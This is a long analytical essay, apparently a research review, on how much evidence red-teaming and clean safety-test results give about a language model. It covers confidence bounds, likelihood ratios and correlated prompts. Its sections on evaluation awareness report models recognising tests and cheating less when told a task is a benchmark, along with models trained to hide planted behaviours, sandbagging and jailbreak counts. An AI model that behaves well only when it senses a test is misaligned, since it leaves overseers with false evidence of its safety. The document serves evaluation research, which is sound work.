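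The software around a model can change the results more than the language does. When Talokar and colleagues added a short set of safety instructions to Qwen3-Next's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), its score on harmful tasks fell by an average of 37% across the seven languages, and its score on harmless tasks fell by about 6%. A filter for malicious prompts reduced the harmful-task score by only 4% in English and less in the other languages. The amount of reasoning also mattered. GPT-5.1 did more of the harmful work with no reasoning than with some, but was slightly safer at the medium reasoning setting than at the high one.

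A clean result for a product with safety instructions and filters is therefore weak evidence about the same model without them, which is how another company might use it. Nor can a clean result for the model alone be safely extended to a product built on it. CSET points out that most exercises test a model in isolation, while an app may pass data between the model and other services, such as a search engine. These connections can create failures that the model alone would not have. How much a model would help someone attack a computer network also depends on the network, which a test of the model leaves out.

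Results also go out of date, because developers replace models and change their safeguards. A newer model is not necessarily safer in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic's safety instructions for claude.ai improved its responses in both settings. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model with different safeguards, so a result has to specify which of the two Anthropic tested.

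### Models that recognise a test

Even if testers closely match the prompts, language and software of real use, they cannot easily remove the signs that the model is being tested. If a model detects these signs and responds to them, it may behave differently in testing than in use. Researchers call the ability to tell testing from use evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations (413) and which came from real use (333). It scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

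Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, because a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to do so when nobody asks. This assumes the models answered honestly, which the researchers did not test. The limit also applies only to the models in the study, and developers have since released more capable ones.

Counting how often models mention a test gives much lower figures. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that frontier models mentioned being tested extremely rarely in its experiments, and describes this as a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found evidence of a gap between recognising and mentioning tests in six open models. At some point in each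 model's internal activity, a simple statistical classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet when given 1,000 test prompts, each model showed no sign of having noticed in at least 93.9% of its responses.

The classifier may partly have detected differences in subject or style rather than recognition of a test. But when Heidari and colleagues shifted the internal activity of four of the models in the direction the classifier associated with tests, their responses mentioned tests more often. The signal therefore seems related to recognition, even though it did not predict which individual responses would mention a test.

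Models appear to be getting better at recognising tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models in a few months. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits of its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model concluded that test recognition had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how the choices changed. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

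It is not obvious whether a model will behave better or worse in an evaluation than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

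In an informal experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The line identifies the task as a test and also suggests that the test is about conduct rather than skill, which fits Hsu and Arnesen's result that the perceived purpose is what matters. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

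If a model's behavior depends on the perceived purpose of a test, red-teaming results are especially likely not to carry over to other contexts. A request for help with fraud, from a user with no history and no apparent reason for asking, makes the test's purpose fairly easy to guess.

### Why many tests may count as little more than one

Test recognition can also undermine the arithmetic of repeated trials. Suppose an unsafe model fails with probability *p* on each test unless it recognises the tests, in which case it behaves well throughout. If *r* is the probability that it recognises them, the chance of a clean result on *n* tests is

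*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first does not change. If *p* is 1 in 200 and *r* is one half, all 600 tests come out clean 52% of the time, and all 6,000 tests still come out clean 50% of the time. A model that never recognised the tests would pass all 600 only 5% of the time.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is safe. If a safe model always passes, the likelihood ratio for a clean result can never fall below *r*. With *r* at one half, a clean result can at most halve the odds that the model is unsafe, however many tests it covers. If *p* were close to 1, a single test would come close to that limit, and the thousands of others would add almost nothing.

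Kaur makes the same argument in more general terms. If a model infers that it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the whole evaluation, every result depends on that choice. All the results together then cannot provide more information about the model's safety than the choice itself does. This follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that no later step can restore information lost in an earlier one.

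This argument depends on the model recognising either all of the tests or none of them. If it had a separate 50% chance of recognising each test, it would pass 600 tests in a row 22% of the time, and 6,000 in a row about once in 3 million attempts. More testing could then still reveal the vulnerability, but it would take twice as many tests as usual.

Real evaluations probably fall in between. In Anthropic's audits, recognition seems to have affected some transcripts and not others, which suggests that the model does not make one decision for all of them. But tests from the same benchmark tend to look alike. For some of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues studied, three frontier models classified the transcripts as tests more than 83% of the time on average. Results from a thousand prompts in one such benchmark may depend on little more than a single judgment by the model that it is being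 tested. Adding a different style of test, or tasks modelled on actual use, is likely to provide more evidence than adding another thousand prompts of the same kind.

A model that hides a flaw and a model without one both produce clean results, so testers often can't tell from the results which one they have. They can check a test by running it on a positive control, a model known to have the flaw. Kaur warns that this check can mislead if the model under examination recognises the test and the control does not. The test would then reliably detect the flaw in the control but miss it in the model under examination.

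## What zero failures in n tests establishes

Suppose testers send a model each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench once, and it refuses them all. Assume for now that the requests are independent random draws from a much larger population of similar ones. If the model failed on 2% of that population, it would have about a 1 in 36,000 chance of refusing all 520. If it failed on 0.1%, the chance would be 59%. The result is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 2% but very weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

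### The upper confidence bound

Somewhere between those two rates lies the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate that the result does not rule out. By convention, statisticians usually work at 95% confidence, which puts the bound at the rate that would produce a clean run 5% of the time. For *n* independent trials, that is the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and solving for *p* gives

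*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 520 trials, the bound is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 requests. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

When *p* is small, the first equation can be simplified to *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For 520 trials, the rule gives 0.58%. Even for 20 trials, it gives 15%, compared with an exact figure of 14%.

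Medicine needed the rule because surgeons often reported operations without a single death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The highest risk consistent with the data ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. Drug regulators expect companies to use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

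A large bound may only reflect a small number of trials. Zero failures in 520 trials gives a bound of 0.57%, and zero in 2,100 gives 0.14%. A developer who tested an old model 520 times and a new one 2,100 times could report that the bound had fallen by three quarters, even if the two models were identical.

The rule of three covers only clean results. For any other number of failures, statisticians use the Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934. If *x* of *n* trials failed, the upper bound is the rate at which *x* or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

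Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* trials fail. When *x* is zero, only the term (1 − *p*)ⁿ remains, so the earlier formula is a special case. One failure in 520 trials would raise the bound from 0.57% to 0.91%.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) applies the method to repeated responses to a single prompt. It uses a two-sided version, which splits the 5% equally between an upper and a lower bound, so zero failures in 520 tests gives an upper bound of 0.71%. The lower bound after zero failures is always zero, so testers lose nothing by using the one-sided figure, but two bounds are directly comparable only if they follow the same convention.

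The calculation also assumes that the testers chose *n* in advance and counted every trial. A clean result no longer supports the same conclusion if they found three failures, retrained the model on those prompts and ran the same 520 again, because the prompts are then no longer a random sample of what the model might face.

### What the bound means at a million queries a day

Broadwater estimates the number of failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. A perfect score on AdvBench's 520 requests does not rule out a failure rate of 0.57%, which would mean about 5,700 failures a day if a model received a million similar queries a day. The calculation does not apply to ordinary traffic.

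Angell and colleagues point out that at a million queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces an average of one harmful output a day. Lowering the upper bound to that rate would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

The figure of 5,700 is an upper limit. The true number could be 5 or zero, and the test would probably have come out clean in either case. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how treating such a limit as a cautious estimate can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-alarm rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that limit as the actual rate made the disorder look less likely, giving her a 1.8% chance of having it, compared with 5.3%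 using a best estimate based on the data and medical experts' opinions.

A developer could make a similar mistake by taking 0.57% as the failure rate of an old model that never failed in testing. A new model that fails 0.3% of the time would then look like an improvement, when it could easily be worse.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

The probability that the failure rate is below 0.57% depends on both the test results and what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. The bound doesn't take those prior beliefs into account, so it doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.57%.

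Winkler and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old dye. But a doctor who expected the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, should now be 95% sure that it is below 0.11%. Starting from no opinion doesn't lead to a single upper bound either, because statisticians have several standard ways to represent having no opinion, and here they give upper bounds from almost zero to 1.8%.

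Bayes' rule separates what the testers believed from what the test added. In its odds form, it is

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

where the odds compare "unsafe" with "safe", and the likelihood ratio compares how probable the result is in each case. Let *p*₁ be the failure rate of an unsafe model and *p*₀ that of a safe one. For *n* clean and independent trials, the likelihood ratio is

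[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

Suppose an unsafe model fails on 1% of requests and a safe one on 0.5%. The unsafe model is then 0.073 times as likely as the safe one to pass 520 trials without a failure, so a tester who began with even odds should lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 7%. If the failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability should fall only to 44%.

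Whenever *p*₁ is larger than *p*₀, the ratio is below 1, so every clean trial lowers the odds that the model is unsafe. If a failure would have been evidence of a vulnerability, its absence is evidence against one, despite the slogan that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". However, a clean run does not prove that the model is safe, and it is very weak evidence if the test would almost certainly have come out clean either way. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a survey in which nobody in a city reports a burglary. This is much stronger evidence that there were no burglaries if 99% of residents answered than if 10% did.

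### How many clean trials a claim requires

Kaur turns the likelihood ratio into a rule for planning tests. Choose a target τ, the largest likelihood ratio that would count as enough evidence of safety. A τ of 0.1, for instance, means that a clean result must cut the odds of an unsafe model at least tenfold. The number of trials needed is

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)] ≈ ln(1/τ) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

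The approximation holds when both rates are small, and it shows that the gap between them is what matters. Kaur assumes throughout that a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. The results depend heavily on this assumption. The table gives Kaur's figures alongside the same calculation for a safe model that never fails.

| What a clean result should do | Safe model's failure rate | Unsafe model fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
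|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | Half the unsafe rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Halve the odds | Zero | 69 | 693 | 6,932 | 69,315 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | Half the unsafe rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | Zero | 230 | 2,302 | 23,025 | 230,258 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | Half the unsafe rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | Zero | 459 | 4,603 | 46,050 | 460,515 |

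The test needs half as many trials as in Kaur's version if the safe model never fails, and about five times as many if the safe model fails 90% as often as the unsafe one, because the two models are then hard to tell apart.

Kaur also calculates that keeping an unsafe model's chance of passing below 5% takes 299 trials if it fails 1 time in 100, and 2,995 if it fails 1 time in 1,000. This calculation needs no assumption about how often safe models fail, but the strength of the evidence still depends on that rate. At the 1-in-100 rate, 299 trials without a failure reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 20 if safe models never fail, but only by a factor of about 4.5 if they fail half as often as unsafe ones. Seven of the eight public test collections that Kaur examined have at least 299 prompts, and none has 2,995.

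Comparing two models takes more data. If one model fails on 0.5% of prompts and another on 1%, testers would need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, their chance is 23%.

### The rate below which testing stops helping

Solving the formula for the failure rate shows a limit on what testing can do. If nobody can run more than *N* independent trials, then below some failure rate even *N* trials with zero failures will not reach the target. With *N* at 100,000 and a modest target of halving the odds, Kaur puts that rate at about 1 in 72,000. For rarer failures, Kaur argues, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm is this rare, since the true rates are mostly unmeasured.

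The boundary depends on the assumptions. If safe models never fail, it drops to about 1 in 144,000, and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which Kaur lists as out of reach, becomes testable with 69,315 trials. The budget of 100,000 trials is also a choice. Angell and colleagues drew more than 3 million responses from each of their five small models, but to only 313 different requests, so these were far from 3 million independent trials. But whichever assumptions one makes, a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials to test for.

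Testers can also count borderline outputs as failures. Kaur notes that this stricter standard raises the failure rate and can make a category feasible to test again. If the judge flags nothing, the sample contains no severe failures either. But safe models presumably produce some borderline outputs too, which narrows the relative gap between the failure rates of safe and unsafe models. A model could also have a rare, severe flaw without being especially prone to borderline answers.

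### Comparing a clean run with a single failure

Kaur's most surprising claim is that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a failure. If exactly one of *n* trials fails, the likelihood ratio is

(*p*₁ / *p*₀) × [(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ⁻¹

A run with no failures lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by the same factor that a run with exactly one failure raises them when *n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) is about half of ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀), where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the failure rates of an unsafe and a safe model. For 520 prompts and a safe model that fails half as often as an unsafe one, this happens at an unsafe failure rate of 0.13%, which Kaur calls the crossing rate. The following effects on the odds that the model is unsafe are converted from Kaur's logarithmic units.

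| Unsafe model's failure rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Divides the odds by 13.7 | Divides the odds by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | Divides by 3.7 | Divides by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | Divides by 1.3 | Multiplies by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | Divides by 1.03 | Multiplies by 1.9 |
| 0.001% | Divides by 1.003 | Multiplies by 2.0 |

Kaur reports that at an unsafe rate of 1%, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. That is correct, but at this rate both results are evidence of safety, because an unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times in 520 trials and a safe one two or three times. A single failure counts against the model only when the unsafe rate is below 0.27%, twice the crossing rate. So a clean run outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the unsafe rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

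Even this band depends on the assumption that safe models fail half as often as unsafe ones. If a safe model never fails, one genuine failure proves that the model is unsafe, and there is no crossing rate. No real language model has a failure rate of exactly zero, but some safe models may come close. If the safe rate is one in a million and the unsafe rate is 0.1%, one failure in 520 tests multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by about 600.

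The judge's false positives then limit how much a flagged output can establish. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs, a safe model will appear to fail at least that often, and a single flagged output multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by only six or seven. If a person confirms the failure, it regains most of its weight as evidence.

The right assumption depends on the question. Assuming half the failure rate suits a developer asking whether a new version has improved on the old one, while assuming a rate near zero suits someone asking whether a model has a specific flaw that most models lack. Both assumptions also allow only two possible rates. A real model could have any rate, and a clean run that makes 1% very unlikely is almost no evidence against 0.01%.

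### How the cost of a mistake sets the target

Kaur derives the target τ from the costs of the two possible errors. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing is the better choice when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/*L*. Since those odds equal the odds before the test, *O*₀, times the likelihood ratio, the target is

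τ = 1 / (*L* × *O*₀)

A regulator who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 to approve release. Under Kaur's assumption about safe models, reaching that ratio takes 915 trials without a failure if the unsafe model fails once in 100 requests, and 92,097 if it fails once in 10,000.

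The number of trials needed depends much more on the failure rate than on how many times worse an unsafe release is than a delay, because it grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. If an unsafe release were a million times worse than a delay, the number of trials would only triple, from 915 to 2,743.

The starting odds are a bigger problem. With *L* at 100, a developer who puts the odds of an unsafe model at 1 to 100 before testing needs no clean trials. The rule is sound if the starting odds are well founded, but a developer eager to release has an incentive to choose low ones. Kaur proposes publishing the cost ratio and the starting odds with the result so that others can dispute them.

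### Trials that are not independent

So far, each of the 520 requests has counted as a separate trial. In practice, the authors of a benchmark often write many prompts from one template or reword the same request several times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the outcomes within a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outcomes from different groups, and 1 if every prompt in a group has the same outcome. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

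Suppose the 520 prompts form 52 groups of ten and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9 and the effective sample size is 274, which raises the upper bound from 0.57% to 1.1%. Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in place of the number of prompts is approximate, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing zero failures. A beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own failure rate, produces a bound of 0.82%. If ρ were 1, the 520 prompts would amount to 52 trials, and both methods would give 5.6%.

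Measured values of ρ vary widely. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured it for two tests of ability. It was about 0.74 for school maths problems generated from the same template, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. When Qiu scored a model on 100 maths problems from ten templates, the standard deviation of the score was 9.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for 100 problems from 100 templates. The 95% confidence intervals that ignored this grouping contained the model's true score only 51% of the time. Prompts that wrap different requests in one jailbreak template may behave more like the maths problems, but neither test measured refusals.

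Testers can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because identical outcomes leave no variation to divide into differences within and between groups. Qiu faced a related problem with tests drawn from very few sources, and solved it by estimating ρ from earlier results. On the programming test, results from ten other systems were enough to predict the spread of a typical new system's scores to within about 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. A red team could similarly use results from an older model that did fail, although ρ differed considerably between systems in Qiu's data.

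Repeated responses to one prompt also form a group. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, ρ within a prompt was 0.258. With 20 responses to each of 120 prompts, the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones. More responses per prompt could not have raised this effective sample size above 120/0.258, or 465.

Kaur found a published example in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. On four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, so the rate that matters to them is the rate per response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number that were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt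 to count, there were between 4 and 20, which puts the rate per response between 0.24% and 1.2%.

If no prompts had failed, instead of four, the choice of unit would have mattered even more. Zero failures in 328 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.91% on the failure rate, and zero in 1,640 responses gives 0.18%. The 0.18% figure is valid only if responses to the same prompt are independent and no prompt is riskier than the rest. That seems unlikely, because one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, according to the model card. The 0.91% bound holds for either unit, because the average rate per response can't exceed the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in five.

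### New prompts or repeated samples

Testers with a fixed budget must choose between more prompts and more responses to each prompt. For estimating an average rate, new prompts are at least as good and usually much better, because the design effect is smallest when every prompt appears once. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways to allocate a budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for 71% of the variation in results, and differences in prompt wording for 6%. Asking more questions once each reduced the error until the questions ran out. After that, a plan that could also vary the prompt wording roughly halved the remaining error.

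The average success rate of harmful requests can stay about the same while an attacker who can resend them becomes more likely to succeed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and sampled 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings. The share of responses that were harmful stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful response in 49 rose with the temperature. Some requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. These changes barely affected the average, but 49 tries were often enough for a request with a small chance to succeed at least once.

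Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers should not compare success rates based on many responses per request with rates based on one, because they measure different things. They criticise an earlier paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The 89% counted requests on which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while the 31% came from a single response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

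Repeated sampling is the right way to find out whether a particular prompt fails too often. To show with 95% confidence that none of 100 prompts has a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, a developer needs 2,995 clean responses to each, or about 300,000 in total. Testing 100 prompts at once requires no further correction, because if even one prompt exceeded the limit, its 2,995 responses would all be clean less than 5% of the time, and the whole run could be clean no more often than that.

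Sending 300,000 different prompts once each takes about as many queries as sending 100 prompts 2,995 times each. If the 300,000 prompts are independent draws from a stated distribution, zero failures limits the average failure rate to 1 in 100,000, but one prompt in 100,000 could still fail every time. Zero failures in the repeated test makes it very unlikely that any of the 100 prompts fails often. But those prompts are only 100 draws from the wider distribution, so 3% of all the other prompts could still fail every time.

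## How much it counts when a skilled attacker fails

A skilled attacker reads each refusal, guesses what caused it and tries something else, whereas a fixed list of prompts doesn't adapt to the model's answers. A skilled attacker's failure therefore seems to deserve more weight than additional refusals from a fixed list. How much more depends on how often the attacker breaks unsafe models and how often they break models that are good enough to release.

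Kaur extends the arithmetic of clean runs to skilled attackers by replacing the failure rate per prompt with two probabilities that describe the whole attack procedure:

- *q*₁ is the chance that the procedure succeeds against an unsafe model.
- *q*₀ is the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one.

A failed campaign therefore has a likelihood ratio of (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀). Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where one bit is enough to halve or double the odds that the model is unsafe:

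evidence per failed campaign = |log₂[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]|

### What one failed campaign is worth

Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a failure, to provide as much evidence, assuming that an unsafe model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000.

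If the team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns together provide only 2.92 bits, less than the single campaign above. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula, and they are not estimates for any real red team. The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to weaker attackers.

| *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Bits from one failed campaign | One failure divides the odds by | Five independent failures divide them by |
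|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 | 9 | 59,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.8 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

An attack success rate measured on vulnerable models gives only *q*₁, so it cannot distinguish the first three rows. But a failed attack is strong evidence of safety only if *q*₁ is high. If an attacker finds the flaw in half of unsafe models, one failed campaign can at most halve the odds that the model is unsafe, even if the attacker never breaks an acceptable model.

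The value of *q*₀ depends on what "acceptable" means. If it means that no attacker of this kind can break the model, *q*₀ is zero, apart from mistakes by the judge. A developer might accept a weaker standard, such as requiring several days of an expert's work to break the model, and a good team could still break a model that meets it. The UK's AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. For a team that good, *q*₀ could be high under any standard that existing systems meet.

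Kaur considers *q*₀ harder to estimate than *q*₁ and suggests using an upper limit when its true value is unknown. For example, if *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is at most 0.5, a failed campaign divides the odds by at least five.

### Why a hundred probes are one trial

These formulas count campaigns, not the prompts inside them. Suppose an expert decides early on that a model's weak point is long conversations, and spends a hundred probes refining that idea. If the real weak point is a particular language, all hundred will fail for the same reason. (Adaptive search causes a related bias in fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs.)

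Kaur counts a second trial only if somebody runs the procedure again from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. If three experts each send a hundred probes and all fail, the developer has three trials, and the upper confidence bound on the chance that another such expert would succeed is 63%. Counting the probes as 300 separate trials would give a bound of 1%, which is why Kaur considers this the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the framework.

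Even separate campaigns may not be fully independent. Experts who learned from the same published attacks will tend to overlook the same flaws.

### Measuring an attacker with planted flaws

To estimate *q*₁, testers can give the red team a positive control, which is a model with a known flaw, without revealing the flaw, and record how often the team finds it. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the detection rate, and that nobody can weigh a negative result without it.

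In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model at length and made ten guesses about what the behaviour was. The agent succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this search 16 times for each combination of model and set of tools.

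With ordinary chat access, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. On the models hardest to audit, the average across tools was 22.2%. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so these detection rates estimate only *q*₁. If the agent never raised a false alarm, a failed search would divide the odds that a model has such a behaviour by about 1.6 with chat access and 2.4 with the best tool. Any false alarms would make these factors smaller.

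An average detection rate can also conceal large differences between flaws. The agent with chat access identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17. It succeeded in 1 of 16 runs on one version of a model biased against AI regulation. If each run had a 35.5% chance of finding any given flaw, five runs would all miss it 11% of the time. If the agent always found 35.5% of flaws and never found the others, five runs would miss 64.5% of all flaws, the same as one run. The agent's actual performance lies between these two cases, so repeating a failed search with the same tools adds less evidence than the formula for independent campaigns implies.

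Changing the tools can help more than repeating the search. Two of the tools that generate varied prompts raised detection of the bias against regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 15 of 16. But extra tools can distract an attacker. When the agent could read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Its overall detection rate fell to 30.9%.

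Human teams may do better, but they provide far fewer trials. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier auditing game in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. That result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single team searched ten models for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests. The researchers decline to give a detection rate, because the team could not repeat the search blind once it had learned the answers. Several techniques looked promising after the game, but the researchers do not consider this strong evidence that the techniques would have worked for a team that did not know which models were sandbagging.

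Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. This kind of narrow training leaves traces inside a model, which Sheshadri and colleagues think could make it easier to audit than one whose problems arose more diffusely. If the model being examined recognises the test, the true *q*₁ is lower still.

### Testing an unguarded version alongside

CSET suggests that tests of safeguards always include an unguarded version of the model, to check that the test could have detected a successful attack. If the unguarded model cannot answer the harmful questions either, or the judge does not recognise its answers as harmful, then finding no successful attacks on the guarded model is no evidence that its safeguards work.

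An unguarded model is easy to break, however. Breaking it shows that the model can produce the harmful answers and that the judge can recognise them, but not that the attackers would find one small gap in a strong defence. A guarded model with a known gap is a better control for testing that.

Weakly defended commercial models can serve as ready-made controls. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026 to look for universal jailbreaks. They defined these as attacks that work on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking. They tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that experts had assembled.

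| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The results for Grok and Gemini show that the procedure can find universal jailbreaks where they are common, which makes the zeros for Claude and GPT much more informative than they would be alone. The experts' combinations succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini. The experts mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively, since the models and topics that were vulnerable to random combinations were also the most vulnerable to expert ones.

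None of 1,000 random combinations succeeded against Claude or GPT, which gives an upper confidence bound of 0.3% on the share of combinations that are universal jailbreaks. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so hundreds of thousands could still be universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so the result covers skilled preparation but not an attacker who learns during the attack. They state that passing the test does not guarantee that a model is secure.

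### How long an attack takes

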